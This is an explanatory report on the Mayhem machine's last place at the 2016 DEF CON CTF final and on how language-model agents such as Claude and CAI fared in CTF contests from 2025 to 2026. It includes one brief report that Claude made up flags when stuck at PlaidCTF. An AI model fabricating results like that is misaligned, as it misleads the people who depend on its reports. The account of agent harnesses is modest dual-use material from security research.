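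PPP's players had seen the same flaw. Tyler said they could crash the program with it, but turning the crash into a valid proof of vulnerability looked really annoying. Eyre recalled that George Hotz, who had unlocked the iPhone as a teenager, was still working on an exploit when PPP saw Mayhem using one against them. ForAllSecure heard that other teams had also noticed the flaw and thought it too hard to bother exploiting.

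According to ForAllSecure's database, Mayhem took an hour and 45 minutes to find a crash that it could turn into a complete exploit for LEGIT_00004, which appeared in round 65. It produced its first crash after 22 minutes, and within 25 minutes it had a crash at the point where a function returns, but it needed another 80 minutes to find the usable one. Brumley writes that Mayhem created the exploit in a fraction of a second, which may be true of the last step.

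Hotz might well have finished the exploit with more time, so the episode doesn't show that people couldn't do it. The players had sensibly judged that a single zero byte was a poor use of their time. Mayhem couldn't judge which bugs looked promising and kept generating crashes until one was usable. Nearly everyone who tells the story was connected to Mayhem or PPP, but the PPP players were describing a machine beating their own team, and the source code that the author later shared with ForAllSecure contains the flaw.

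### Why people copied Mayhem's patches

Because patches were public, a team could save hours of work by installing a rival's. But that patch might contain a *backdoor*, a hidden weakness that the rival knew how to exploit. This was a realistic fear in 2016. 宋 says Shellphish's automatic patching tool could add a backdoor to a program, and ForAllSecure had considered using backdoored patches in the machine-only contest before deciding that the trick might go wrong. Patches at DEF CON are still public, and some teams still plant backdoors in them, according to SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025*.

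Checking a rival's patch could be as hard as writing one. According to 宋, a tool had rebuilt the machine instructions of all the programs, and 宋 could not understand the result.

PPP nevertheless took Mayhem's patches many times when they looked good. Tyler said PPP's players knew how Mayhem worked, so they knew it would not insert a backdoor. Other teams lacked this inside knowledge but copied Mayhem's patches too. Tyler's explanation is that they saw that another team had chosen Mayhem's version and assumed that team had good reason to.

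Strong teams risked their own scores by copying Mayhem's patches, which is decent evidence that the patches were good. It is weaker evidence that they were better than a person could write, because a team might choose an adequate patch from a source it trusted over an excellent one that could be a trap. Mayhem earned no points when a rival used its patches, and the rival became harder to attack.

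### The final scores and the rescoring

LegitBS published these results in September 2016. CTFtime lists the same scores.

| Place | Team | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PPP | 113,555 |
| 2 | b1o0p | 98,891 |
| 3 | DEFKOR | 97,468 |
| 4 | HITCON | 93,539 |
| 5 | KaisHack GoN | 91,331 |
| 6 | LC↯BC | 84,412 |
| 7 | Eat Sleep Pwn Repeat | 80,859 |
| 8 | binja | 80,812 |
| 9 | pasten | 78,518 |
| 10 | Shellphish | 78,044 |
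| 11 | 9447 | 77,722 |
| 12 | Dragon Sector | 75,320 |
| 13 | !SpamAndHex | 73,993 |
| 14 | Samurai (侍) | 73,368 |
| 15 | Mayhem | 72,047 |

Some retellings give different scores. In Vamosi's podcast, which ForAllSecure produces, PPP has 133,000 points and Mayhem finishes only 300 points behind the next team, whereas the official gap was 1,321.

The official scores come from a rerun of the game that LegitBS carried out after the event. LegitBS had told some teams that the scoring system would run each proof of vulnerability again in every round after its submission, as in the ShadyTel example. During the event, the organizers noticed that the system was not doing this, so teams had to resubmit an attack to keep earning points from it. LegitBS admitted its mistake, promised to correct it afterwards, and ran the game again with the repeated attacks included, which took longer than it had expected.

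The correction gave teams the points they had been promised, but it could not account for how they would have played differently. A team attacked once during the weekend might have seen no urgent need to patch. In the rerun, the same attack could hit that team repeatedly, and the team had no chance to respond. PPP won either way, since Fuzyll was already linking on August 13 to a PPP member's account of the victory. The results announcement gives only the corrected totals, so it doesn't show whether the rerun helped or hurt Mayhem.

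LegitBS promised to release the material needed to find out: complete databases of the original game and the rerun, network recordings from the rerun, and the source code of the game engine and all the challenges. Its event page, Legitimate Business Syndicate's *DEF CON Capture the Flag 2016* (2016), links to a download of the data from the final.

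## Why Mayhem finished last

Mayhem ended the 2016 final 41,508 points behind PPP and 1,321 points behind the fourteenth-placed team, a gap of less than 2% of Mayhem's own score. Almost any handicap could explain the gap to fourteenth place, but the gap to PPP must have a cause that held Mayhem back for most of the weekend.

Most of the testimony comes from *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, a podcast episode produced by ForAllSecure, which made Mayhem. Three of its four guests, Rebert, Tyler and Ned, helped build the machine and co-wrote the paper describing it, *The Mayhem Cyber Reasoning System* (Avgerinos, Brumley and colleagues, 2018). The fourth, Eyre, played for PPP and did not work on Mayhem. The builders had a reason to make excuses for their machine, but Tyler and Ned also belonged to the team that won, and Tyler admits that Mayhem didn't do very well at all.

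### A few hard programs instead of many easy ones

Tyler thinks Mayhem finished last partly because the programs were much harder than those of August 4. The organizers, Legitimate Business Syndicate, broadly support this. Their *Finals* (2017) says that the programs for a DEF CON final have to be difficult both to attack and to defend, and ideally contain several unrelated flaws.

Mayhem had not broken many of the easier programs in DARPA's contest either. By Team Shellphish's count, it exploited 11 of the 82, including 10 in the first 49 rounds, before it stalled. If DARPA released programs at a steady pace, those 10 were about a quarter of the programs released by then. At the same rate, Mayhem would have exploited two of DEF CON's eight programs, which were harder.

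Hard programs explain Mayhem's last place only if they hurt it more than the human teams. They probably did, because people make better use of extra time. DARPA's contest had nine hours of play for 82 programs, or less than seven minutes each. If the DEF CON final ran for eight hours a day, its eight programs had three hours each, about 27 times as long. A team of ten would have roughly one person-hour per program at DARPA's pace and 30 at DEF CON's, enough to read a difficult program closely and discuss it.

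On the same hardware, Mayhem would also have had 27 times as much computing power for each program. But each independent "if" doubles the number of paths through a program, so a tool that follows every path could handle fewer than five additional "if"s with 27 times the computing power. Mayhem was more selective about which paths it followed and also had a fuzzer, so this calculation overstates the problem, but the benefit of extra computing power does shrink quickly.

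DEF CON also had only eight programs, which left Mayhem less room for failure. On August 4, with more programs in play, it could fail on most of them and still build a lead from the rest.

Speed lost value for a similar reason. A program in DARPA's contest stayed in play for about 17 rounds, or roughly an hour and a half, so a system that found an attack an hour before its rivals was the only one able to use it for most of that time. If a program stays in play for two eight-hour days, a one-hour lead covers a sixteenth of the time.

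### A scoring system Mayhem had never connected to

Mayhem also had to play through unfamiliar software. Tyler says DARPA worried that a weakness in its scoring system might leak, so it had the DEF CON organizers write a separate one that was supposed to accept the same commands. The organizers had no real chance to test it with Mayhem.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, who built a rival machine, confirm that DARPA never gave the finalists a copy of its scoring system that they could run. The finalists practiced on a partial stand-in that produced no sample traffic and ran no attacks. DARPA's real system connected to them at unannounced times for an average of 30 minutes, enough for five rounds. Mayhem therefore came to DEF CON with little practice on the system it was built for and none on that system's replacement.

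LegitBS normally tested its cables and network rules on the Thursday before a final. In 2016 that Thursday was August 4, when Mayhem was sealed behind DARPA's wall and nobody yet knew which of the seven machines would be playing. The organizers don't say in their accounts whether they tested the connection some other way, but they do mention that their scoring software for 2016 was different from what they used in every other year.

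Ned remembers some "tiny misconfigurations", and Tyler mentions a couple of problems without naming them. The only problem they describe in detail was in the traffic feed.

### The reversed traffic records

Rebert says the feed reversed the sender and receiver, contrary to DARPA's specification. In Tyler's example, when PPP attacked Mayhem, the record showed Mayhem attacking PPP.

Suppose, for example, that the tiny program with the flaw hidden behind the number 2055 prints "Number?" before it reads the number and "Message?" before it reads the message. A rival breaks in by sending 2055 and then 40 bytes of text. The simplest way for a machine to learn from the recording is to extract what the rival sent, send it to a private copy of the program and watch for a crash.

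| | Correct record | Reversed record |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labeled as the visitor's | 2055, then 40 bytes of text | "Number?", then "Message?" |
| What the private copy does with them | Accepts the number, copies the text and crashes | Reads the letters "Numb" as a number, finds that it isn't 2055 and stops |
| What the machine learns | A working way to reach the flaw | Nothing |

With a correct record of the traffic, the machine can copy the number 2055 instead of searching for it. The organizers' harmless test requests also help, because they contain valid commands that a fuzzer can start altering. Order of the Overflow, which ran later DEF CON finals, says competitors have traditionally searched the traffic for attacks. Tyler considers traffic especially important with hard programs, where it gives the first idea of what the program does. The fault therefore deprived Mayhem of these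 inputs on the kind of program where they would have reduced the searching most.

Tyler says PPP's players saw that the records were wrong and flipped them. They knew which attacks they had launched, and anyone reading a recording in which the visitor asks "Number?" and the program answers would suspect that the labels were swapped. Rebert says Mayhem's builders had not designed it to look for errors in the specification, and it never interpreted the feed correctly. PPP may have been quicker than most teams because some of its players had worked with the platform for two years.

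After Rebert's overnight repair, Mayhem could analyze all the traffic it saw, and it found a few more crashes. Rebert thought this was significant because there were so few to find, but he doesn't say whether any became a working attack. He also doesn't say which night he made the repair, but Mayhem must have played at least the first day, and possibly the first two, without learning anything from its opponents' attacks.

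The organizers don't confirm any of this. When LegitBS announced the results, it admitted that its system had failed to rerun attacks in later rounds, but it did not mention the traffic feed. Rebert encountered the problem on Mayhem's side and Tyler on PPP's, so it very likely happened, but both of them built Mayhem.

### From a crash to a working attack

According to ForAllSecure's *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, Ned worked on the part of Mayhem that turned its findings into exploits, and thinks machines were weakest at this step. Finding an input that crashes a program is a fairly well-defined problem. Turning the crash into an attack gets messier the closer the attack comes to working, and the methods for doing this change from year to year, though the flaws have changed little in a decade.

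Ned's example is a common protection that places a program's data at random addresses, so an attacker who can overwrite a stored address doesn't know what to write there. The attacker has to find a second flaw that reveals an address, work out the right value from it, and then use the first flaw to write that value. People have to tell a machine that such combinations exist and what each flaw looks like.

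In the machine-only final, Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for 15. Team Shellphish blame part of this gap on faults in their own software, including scheduling problems they could not identify. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues also describe a design limit. Their system recognized four types of crash and had a list of techniques to try on each, but it could not use other functions of the program to prepare the memory before triggering the flaw, as a person often does.

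Suppose a program stores notes next to one another in memory, and an overlong note spills into whatever comes after it. The spill does little harm if it lands in another note. A person would create a note, then an account whose record contains an important address, so that the two are side by side, and then make the note too long. A machine that starts from a crash and changes only the overlong text will never add the command that creates the account. It can succeed only if its fuzzer happens to find a crash where the memory is already arranged correctly.

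Mayhem was a different system, and it produced at least one exploit that needed several steps, the zero-byte exploit. It found that exploit by producing crashes until it reached one it could use. That method can succeed on a small flaw and still fail on most of a very hard set of programs.

The same program also shows how machines miss flaws. Its author had planted a flaw that leaked memory, while Mayhem's exploit used an accidental one that caused a crash. Crashes are easy to detect, but a leak can look like an ordinary reply, so a machine can detect it only if somebody has programmed it to recognize leaks. Some systems had been programmed to handle leaks, including Mechanical Phish, which had a component for extracting secret data through them.

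The best evidence about choosing where to look for flaws comes from Shellphish's mixed entry, in which people competed alongside Mechanical Phish. The players' inputs often led Mechanical Phish to flaws it could not have reached alone. Mayhem had no human teammates whose inputs it could copy, and until Rebert's repair it couldn't copy its rivals' inputs either.

### Brumley's comparison of people and machines

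Brumley credits people with abstraction (leaving out details that don't matter), intuition about which code deserves attention, and the creativity to invent new classes of attack. Brumley pairs these strengths, respectively, with machines' precision, brute force, and ability to apply a known class of attack to every program in the world. Brumley founded Mayhem's company and mentored PPP, so the comparison flatters both teams, but its claims can be checked against the match.

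| People | Machines | What happened at DEF CON |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Precision | PPP saw that the traffic labels were reversed. Mayhem worked out what a single misplaced zero byte could do. |
| Intuition | Brute force | PPP's players expected the zero byte to be annoying to exploit, and one was still working on it when Mayhem attacked. Mayhem had kept trying until it had an exploit. |
| Creativity | Scale | The rules accepted only two kinds of proof, and there were only eight programs. |

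The first pair is well supported, although Brumley exaggerates when he writes that the program state behind Mayhem's exploit would "far exceed human understanding". George Hotz was working on the same flaw when Mayhem's attack arrived, and Tyler later explained the exploit in a few sentences.

The value of human intuition is harder to judge. PPP's players sensed that the zero byte would be annoying to exploit, and Hotz made slow progress on it, but Mayhem exploited it first. PPP still won by a wide margin, but it is impossible to say how much of that lead came from looking for flaws in better places without knowing which flaws the top teams exploited.

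The match provides the least evidence about creativity. Brumley's example of creativity is the timing attack, in which an attacker learns a secret from how long a program takes to answer. Every attack in this contest had to either gain control of two registers or read four bytes of secret memory, so teams had little reason to invent a new class of attack. Tyler, Ned and Eyre don't recall anyone doing so.

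Scale might have mattered more than the total of eight programs suggests, because the teams' patches created up to 120 different versions to track. On August 4, however, Team Shellphish did not dare run its heavier analysis on rivals' patched programs because a patch could contain a trap, and it knew of no other team that ran such analysis. Shellphish's own patches included an instruction that froze a widely used emulator and also froze the organizers' display system. It is unclear whether Mayhem analyzed its human opponents' patches in any depth.

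Brumley's list also leaves out Mayhem's most easily documented weakness, its inability to tell when something had gone wrong. Rebert describes this by saying that machines are "not very flexible". This weakness could perhaps go under abstraction, but it has little to do with hacking itself.

### What the repair means for the result

LegitBS congratulated Mayhem as the first autonomous computer system to play the DEF CON final. But by the standard of the previous day's contest, Mayhem stopped being autonomous when Rebert repaired its code overnight. According to the DARPA referees' log, even a reboot counted as human input into an autonomous system, and the rival teams refused to allow one when Mayhem stalled on August 4. Rebert's repair was a much bigger intervention than a reboot because it changed the program itself.

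Mike Walker, who ran that contest, explained on ForAllSecure's podcast that recovery was allowed if the hardware or the contest's own framework had caused the failure. The reversed records were a fault in the framework, so Mayhem might have qualified. But DARPA had only prepared to reinstall systems from discs the teams had handed in beforehand, and Mayhem needed new code to avoid the same confusion after a reinstall.

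The flaws Mayhem found, and its exploits and patches, can reasonably count as the machine's own work, since nobody suggests that Rebert told it which programs to attack or how. But it needed human help to keep playing for three days.

Ned thinks the technical problems spoiled the comparison, and says nobody still knows how Mayhem would have done with everything equal. LegitBS's general policy lends this some support. After hardware and scoring faults, LegitBS recalculated scores because it considered it unfair to penalize teams for problems they couldn't work around. Mayhem couldn't work around the reversed records either, but no recalculation could give it credit for attacks it never learned.

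PPP did work around the bad data, however, and coping with such data is a normal part of a live final. Order of the Overflow recalls that on the last day of the 2018 final, the captain of the team DEFKOR00T told the organizers that it had been exploiting one service for about 45 minutes and getting only flags full of zeros. The organizers fixed the fault, and the team became the first to score on that service. A machine like Mayhem would presumably have gone on submitting zeros. Rebert first called the comparison not entirely fair, then added that maybe it was, because machines aren't flexible.

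Mayhem's record that week is hard to blame entirely on bad luck. On August 4 it kept sending attacks for programs that were no longer in play, and its builders noticed the problem before the system detected it. Ned said a real team would have diagnosed and corrected that failure. Within four days, Mayhem had failed twice at its interface with the game, once because of its own error and once because of the organizers'. Both failures count against its ability to take a human team's place.

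They are much weaker evidence of how well Mayhem found flaws. Mayhem finished only 1,321 points behind fourteenth place, so one more working attack a day earlier might have kept it out of last place. But a few more crashes would hardly have brought it near PPP. Hard programs and the difficulty of turning crashes into attacks better explain the gap with PPP.

### What the game data could settle

LegitBS promised to release databases and source code, and its event page links to a download. These could replace much of this testimony. Players have used such data before. roptimus (2014) analyzed the scoring database from the 2013 final and found that PPP had clearly won, but that the order below first place was much less certain. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll used the raw data from the machine-only final to trace Mayhem's idle rounds.

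The simplest check is to list Mayhem's successful attacks by program and round. This would test the rumor that Mayhem had solved seven of the eight programs and show whether its attacks increased after the first or second night, as they should have if the reversed records had been limiting them. Comparing the game engine's source code with DARPA's published traffic tools could show whether the sender and receiver were reversed.

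The databases of the original game and the rerun could also show whether Mayhem was last before LegitBS corrected the scores. Brumley says it beat some teams on two of the three days. LegitBS normally showed scores and rankings on Friday, only rankings on Saturday and nothing on Sunday. If it did the same in 2016, the two days Brumley mentions may be the two when the standings were visible.

The correction could well have moved Mayhem down a place. Its builders designed it to submit attacks against every team in every round. If it did so at DEF CON, it had already earned many of the points that the rerun later gave to people who had uploaded an attack only once.

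No database can show what Mayhem would have done with correct records on the first day. To find out, somebody would have to run Mayhem again on that day's traffic, but LegitBS promised network recordings only from the rerun.

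## Language-model agents in puzzle competitions against people

Mayhem applied the same few techniques, mainly fuzzing and symbolic execution, to every program it received, and it could play only on DECREE. A language-model agent picks a method after reading the challenge, writes the code it needs and tries something else when a command fails. The same agent can therefore attempt challenges involving a coded message, a website or a compiled program.

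Most contests between language-model agents and people have been puzzle competitions, and the agents' results in them improved a great deal between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

### How an agent plays

A challenge might consist of a file of scrambled bytes and the hint "one key fits all", in a contest where every flag begins with "flag{". A program called a *harness* gives the language model the challenge text and tools, such as a command line on a Linux machine. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes another command.

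The agent might begin by displaying the file, whose first five bytes are 24, 2e, 23, 25 and 39 in hexadecimal. It tries shifting every byte by a fixed amount and gets nonsense. Then it tries XOR, which combines each byte with a key and is reversed by applying the same key again. Combining the first byte, 24, with the code for the letter "f", 66, gives a key of 42. The same key turns the next four bytes into "lag{", so the key is right. The agent decodes the rest and submits the flag, and the contest site immediately accepts or rejects it.

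That instant verdict helps agents a lot, as Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) points out. Most challenges are also small and self-contained, and models learn from the solutions players have published for thousands of older ones. Professional security testing offers much less of this help. A tester searches a huge system for an unknown number of flaws and has to work out whether each apparent flaw is real.

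A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once. The first widely used models held 8,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), often too few to fit one challenge and the tool output, according to Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*. By early 2026, some models could hold nearly a million. In its 2025 contests, Anthropic worked around the limit by having Claude save a summary of its progress to a file and continue from there.

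Running many copies of an agent takes little extra work. When Macaulay and colleagues asked the organizers of a university contest for beginners about their AI policy, the organizers replied in good faith that language models weren't much help. As an experiment, the researchers later ran an agent that downloaded every challenge and started a separate solver for each one, and it solved twenty in under ten minutes.

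### Palisade's two events in March 2025

Palisade Research held its first contest, AI vs. Humans, with the training company Hack The Box from March 14 to 16, 2025. It offered 20 challenges over 48 hours and $7,500 in prizes for AI teams. To make entry easy for AI teams, Petrov and Volkov (2025, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*) chose only cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges that an entrant could solve on its own computer, and set the difficulty so that Palisade's existing agent, React&Plan, would solve about half.

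Of the 403 teams that registered, 152 human teams and 6 AI teams solved at least one challenge. One AI team was Palisade itself, which ran two agents. A week later, two of the AI teams entered four agents in Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box's large annual contest, which had 62 challenges of many kinds.

| Agent | AI vs. Humans: solved of 20 | Place | Cyber Apocalypse: solved of 62 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
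| CAI | 19 | 20 | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
| FCT | 19 | 30 | | |
| imperturbable | 19 | 33 | | |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | | |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | | |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |
| Palisade's Aider | | | 3 | 2,953 |

The first contest was too easy to rank the best agents by ability. Four of the seven solved everything except the same last challenge, so only speed separated them. They were about as fast as the leading human teams, which surprised Petrov and Volkov, who asked the human players how they had kept up. The players said they had competed in many contests and knew the standard techniques.

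Cyber Apocalypse was a very different test for the same agents. Palisade's Claude Code entry, an off-the-shelf coding agent with a prompt about solving challenges, solved 5 of 62 challenges, down from 19 of 20. Petrov and Volkov blame the harness because it could not interact with remote machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. That can't be the whole explanation, since roughly 21 challenges were still within the agent's reach and it solved only 5. CAI had the best result among the agents, solving just under a third of the challenges. It still finished in the top 10% of the field, in which more than half of the human teams solved nothing.

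### The one-hour estimate

Petrov and Volkov used the Cyber Apocalypse results to estimate how long a task an agent could handle, with a method from the evaluation group METR. The method fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures on tasks for which human times are known. One way to write the curve is

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)**

where *t* is the time people take, *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the *time horizon*. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half. If *h* were one hour and *b* were 1, the agent would solve 80% of challenges that take people 15 minutes and 20% of those that take four hours.

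The human times came from Hack The Box's measure of difficulty, which is the time a median participant takes from first opening a challenge to submitting its flag. The resulting horizon was about one hour, and it stayed at the same order of magnitude whether a small or a large share of the human teams counted as experts.

Petrov and Volkov write in their abstract that agents can "reliably" solve challenges that take people an hour or less, but most people would not call a 50% success rate on challenges that take an hour reliable.

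The human times are also rough. The clock keeps running while a player eats, sleeps or works on something else, which makes a challenge look longer than it is. On the hardest challenges the times are probably too short, because only players who submit a flag have a finishing time, and those players tend to be the strongest.

CAI's makers say they stopped it after three hours of a contest that lasted days. If so, CAI, the best agent in the data, had little time for long challenges, and the one-hour figure may be too low even for March 2025. The figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate for agents of that month.

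### Claude's entries in 2025

Anthropic first entered a puzzle competition almost by accident. Keane Lucas, a researcher on the company's security-testing team, was in a hotel when PicoCTF began and wondered whether Claude could do some of the challenges, according to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025). Lucas pasted the first challenge into the public chat site, and Claude solved it after Lucas downloaded a tool it needed.

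Lucas later entered other contests with just the chat site and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The most advanced model available for the spring entries was Claude Sonnet 3.7. People helped mostly by installing software.

| Competition | Date | Intended for | Claude solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF | March 7–17 | Mainly high-school students | 32 of 41 |
| AI vs. Humans | March 14–16 | AI teams and an open human field | 19 of 20 |
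| PlaidCTF | April 4 | Expert teams | 0 |
| DEF CON qualifier | April 12–14 | Expert teams | 0 |
| Airbnb's invitational | June 24–26 | Teams from technology companies | 15 of 30 |

Claude was probably the team listed as FCT in AI vs. Humans. FCT finished 30th, as Claude did, and Petrov and Volkov count it as the only team from a frontier AI laboratory. It started 32 minutes late but, measured from its own start, kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes, with several copies working on different challenges. Axios, which must be describing the same contest, reports that Claude solved 11 of the 20 challenges in ten minutes and five more in the next ten.

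At Airbnb's event, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and fell to 39th as human teams worked through harder challenges. Its early speed was therefore a poor guide to how much it could solve with more time.

Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF, the first of the two expert contests, despite numerous attempts, and it made up flags when it got stuck, according to the abstract of Lucas's DEF CON talk, *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (2025). PlaidCTF is run by PPP, the team that beat Mayhem and everyone else in 2016. Claude also solved nothing at the second contest, the DEF CON qualifier a week later, as Anthropic had expected.

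Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF, which put it level with about 70% of the teams but behind the expert teams the contest was written for. A zero also doesn't show how close an agent came, since a puzzle contest gives no credit for a nearly complete attack.

### CAI's five contests

The Spanish company Alias Robotics makes CAI, the agent that did best in both of Palisade's events. Its staff wrote the main account of CAI's 2025 season, *Cybersecurity AI: The World's Top AI Agent for Security Capture-the-Flag (CTF)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), so they are reporting on their own product.

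| Contest | Field | Time CAI was active | Best place | Final place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 163 teams | 3 hours | 6th | 21st | 19 of 20 flags |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 teams | 3 hours | 22nd | 859th | 30 of 77 flags |
| Dragos OT CTF | Over 1,200 teams | 24 hours | 1st | 6th | 32 of 34 challenges |
| UWSP Pointer Overflow | 635 teams | 24 hours | 14th | 21st | 58 challenges |
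| Neurogrid | 155 AI teams | 48 hours | 1st | 1st | 41 of 45 flags |

Some of these figures differ slightly from Palisade's. Petrov and Volkov rank CAI 20th in the first contest. For the second, they count challenges rather than flags, and some challenges had more than one flag.

CAI's strongest result against people came in the Dragos contest, which was about industrial control systems. CAI reached 10,000 points in 5.42 hours and led at hours 7 and 8. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues advertise its pace as 37% faster than elite human teams, but they compare CAI's points per hour with the average of five teams, one of which took over 20 hours. The fastest human team reached 10,000 points about ten minutes after CAI.

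The company switched CAI off after 24 of the 48 hours, and five human teams finished ahead of it. CAI had already stopped scoring at hour 20, so the pause alone doesn't explain its rank. The top three teams finished exactly 1,000 points ahead of it, the value of one of the two challenges it hadn't solved.

CAI won $50,000 at Neurogrid, which had no human teams. Yet Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write in their discussion that CAI took 64 minutes there to reach a score that took "human teams" more than a day. Their results section shows that the slower competitor was another AI team. They also cite a first place at Dragos as proof of CAI's dominance, without mentioning in the same sentence that CAI finished sixth there.

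How much people helped during these contests is unclear. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the design "minimal-intervention", but they describe people operating CAI remotely through a human-in-the-loop feature. They don't record how often anyone used it, so CAI's entries could fall anywhere from no contact to occasional steering on the scale of human help.

CAI is designed to reduce the cost of running an agent for days. It mostly uses alias1, the company's own model, and switches to a stronger model for a few steps when alias1's uncertainty rises far enough. One of its two measures of uncertainty is *perplexity*, which is 1 when a model gives every token it writes a probability of 100% and 2 when its average uncertainty is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity averaged 1.21 in one session. The company estimates that this design costs $119 per billion tokens,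 compared with $5,940 for using Claude Opus 4.5 throughout.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that puzzle competitions are "a solved game" for well-built agents, but their evidence from 2025 doesn't support this. CAI captured fewer than half the flags at Cyber Apocalypse, although it played for only three hours. A few months later, the claim seemed much more plausible for easy and medium contests.

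### Whole contests solved in early 2026

In February 2026 a group of Claude-based agents played the 24-hour BearcatCTF unattended and solved 40 of its 44 challenges, according to *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* by Qiushi, who built them. One agent read the challenge list, assigned the work and decided when to give up on a dead end, while another solved the challenges. They finished 20th out of 362 teams. CTFtime lists the event as a puzzle contest for all skill levels.

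At BSidesSF, a San Francisco contest of easy to medium difficulty, only the winning team came close to solving every challenge in 2025. In 2026, sixteen teams solved them all, and the top ten had automated the whole process, according to Include Security, which had a staff member in the contest. That player, competing alone, had placed fifth in 2025 and estimated that the same unaided effort would have placed about 75th in 2026.

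The player used a Linux machine full of hacking tools and a $100-a-month Claude subscription. They opened a separate session for each challenge and instructed Claude to solve it and keep track of progress. With occasional steering, Claude solved nearly every challenge, but not fast enough for the top ten. The leading teams had programs that detected each new challenge, set several agents on it at once and submitted any flag that appeared. In the winning system, from Veria Labs, a small, fast model solved the easy challenges while slower models reasoned about the rest. A coordinating model passed useful discoveries to any agent that was stuck.

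Human players also noticed the change in harder contests. Macaulay and colleagues report that at the 2026 qualifier for DiceCTF, a prominent international event, language models solved all but the hardest of the binary exploitation challenges, in which players attack compiled programs much as Mayhem did. The unsolved challenge was an attack on the Linux kernel. The models were working for human teams, so the result is evidence of what they can solve but not of how a machine would place on its own.

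Macaulay and colleagues attribute the jump around January and February 2026 mainly to longer context windows, which let models take in far more text at once. They also argue, from published benchmarks, that a good harness improves results more than moving to the next generation of model. Both explanations are plausible, but new models, longer context windows and better harnesses arrived at almost the same time, so contest results can't isolate the effect of each.

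### The KAIST agent at Codegate

At the Codegate final in Seoul on July 23 and 24, 2026, an agent competed without human help against a strong international field. CTFtime lists the online preliminary as a puzzle contest, and the final had the same format. Each challenge was worth fewer points as more teams solved it, according to 김 (2026), in *[현장] "KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*, a report from the venue.

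The preliminary drew 3,333 people from 88 countries, and twenty teams from eight countries reached the general final. KAIST's agent competed as the 21st entrant and finished 18th, ahead of three teams.

An hour into the 24-hour final, the agent was 18th with 750 points. Three hours later it was 7th, and one of the event's staff told 김 that it had briefly been higher. It then dropped back to 18th. This looks like Claude's fast start and long stall at Airbnb's event. However, the event's staff also told 김 that many teams had solved challenges but were still checking their answers before submitting them. An agent that submits each flag immediately would look better at that stage than it was.

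The agent came second in the junior division, beating all but one of the twenty human finalists, who were all under 19 and played alone for 12 hours. Against teams in the other division, it finished close to the bottom. The rules let the two divisions share some challenges and differ on others, so the two results aren't a clean comparison of teenagers with professionals.

*해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports the judgment that the agent still fell short of human strategy on complex problems. Its subheading attributes victory in the contest to how teams combined several AI models. If that is right, the agent was competing against strong players who also had AI. Its 18th place would then show that a good team could add a lot to what AI did alone, but not where the agent would have placed against people without AI.

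### The hardest contests and the bans

According to Include Security, agents working alone could not solve most challenges in the hardest contests, such as hxp and DEF CON, as of April 2026. At DEF CON in August 2025, teams solved two challenges with major help from language models, which were of little use on the others. Members of Organizers, a semi-retired top team, said the best contests still had enjoyable hard challenges that the models could not easily solve. This assessment may have soon become outdated, given how much changed at BSidesSF in a year.

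The DEF CON qualifier of May 2026 had 686 teams and allowed AI-assisted work as long as people led it, according to a Brazilian entrant in CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026). Claude scored zero in the 2025 qualifier, and 2026 offers no obvious comparable result because teams could openly mix human and machine work. Help Net Security reported that the best human team still solved more challenges than the best AI team in Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark.

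Some organizers have banned the models altogether. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* objects that the best way to compete is now to improve your agents instead of learning a subject. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a former member of a top international team, argues that frontier AI has permanently broken the open format.

RITSEC, a university contest, prohibited players from letting models solve its challenges in 2026 and disqualified more than 100 of about 800 teams. One of its organizers, sylvie (2026), believes that Anthropic employees ran the disqualified team jeanclaude and that employees of the Chinese company Z.ai ran two others, polap and molpha (*ritsec 2026*). The Z.ai group identified itself when it asked to be readmitted. Someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and promised new safeguards. Because they were disqualified, these teams have no final rankings. Even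 a contest that forbids agents may no longer provide a field made up only of human teams. Of the 50 top-ranked teams on CTFtime, 36 played at RITSEC and only 8 avoided disqualification.

### Which challenges stop agents and which stop people

Agents and people often fail on the same challenges, but the overlap is far from complete. The challenge that no AI team solved in AI vs. Humans was also the hardest for the human teams, and only about 14% of them solved it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares solve rates from one competition, in which agents did better than human teams in every category except reverse engineering, where they were about 10 percentage points behind. About 92% of the agents solved one logic challenge, compared with 44% of the human teams.

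RITSEC's organizers used this difference as a trap. sylvie wrote challenges that should take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes and a language model almost no time, then looked closely at teams that solved them too quickly. One challenge computed each character of the flag from a tower of powers, keeping only the remainder after division by 256. The numbers soon become far too large to calculate, since even a tower of four 3s gives a number with more than three trillion digits.

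The remainder is easy to find with some number theory. The remainders of the powers of 3 after division by 256 repeat every 64 steps, so only the exponent's remainder after division by 64 matters. For the tower of four 3s, that remainder is 59, and 3 to the power 59 leaves 59 after division by 256. A person has to work out what the program is doing and then remember or look up the trick. sylvie expected a model to recognize it at once.

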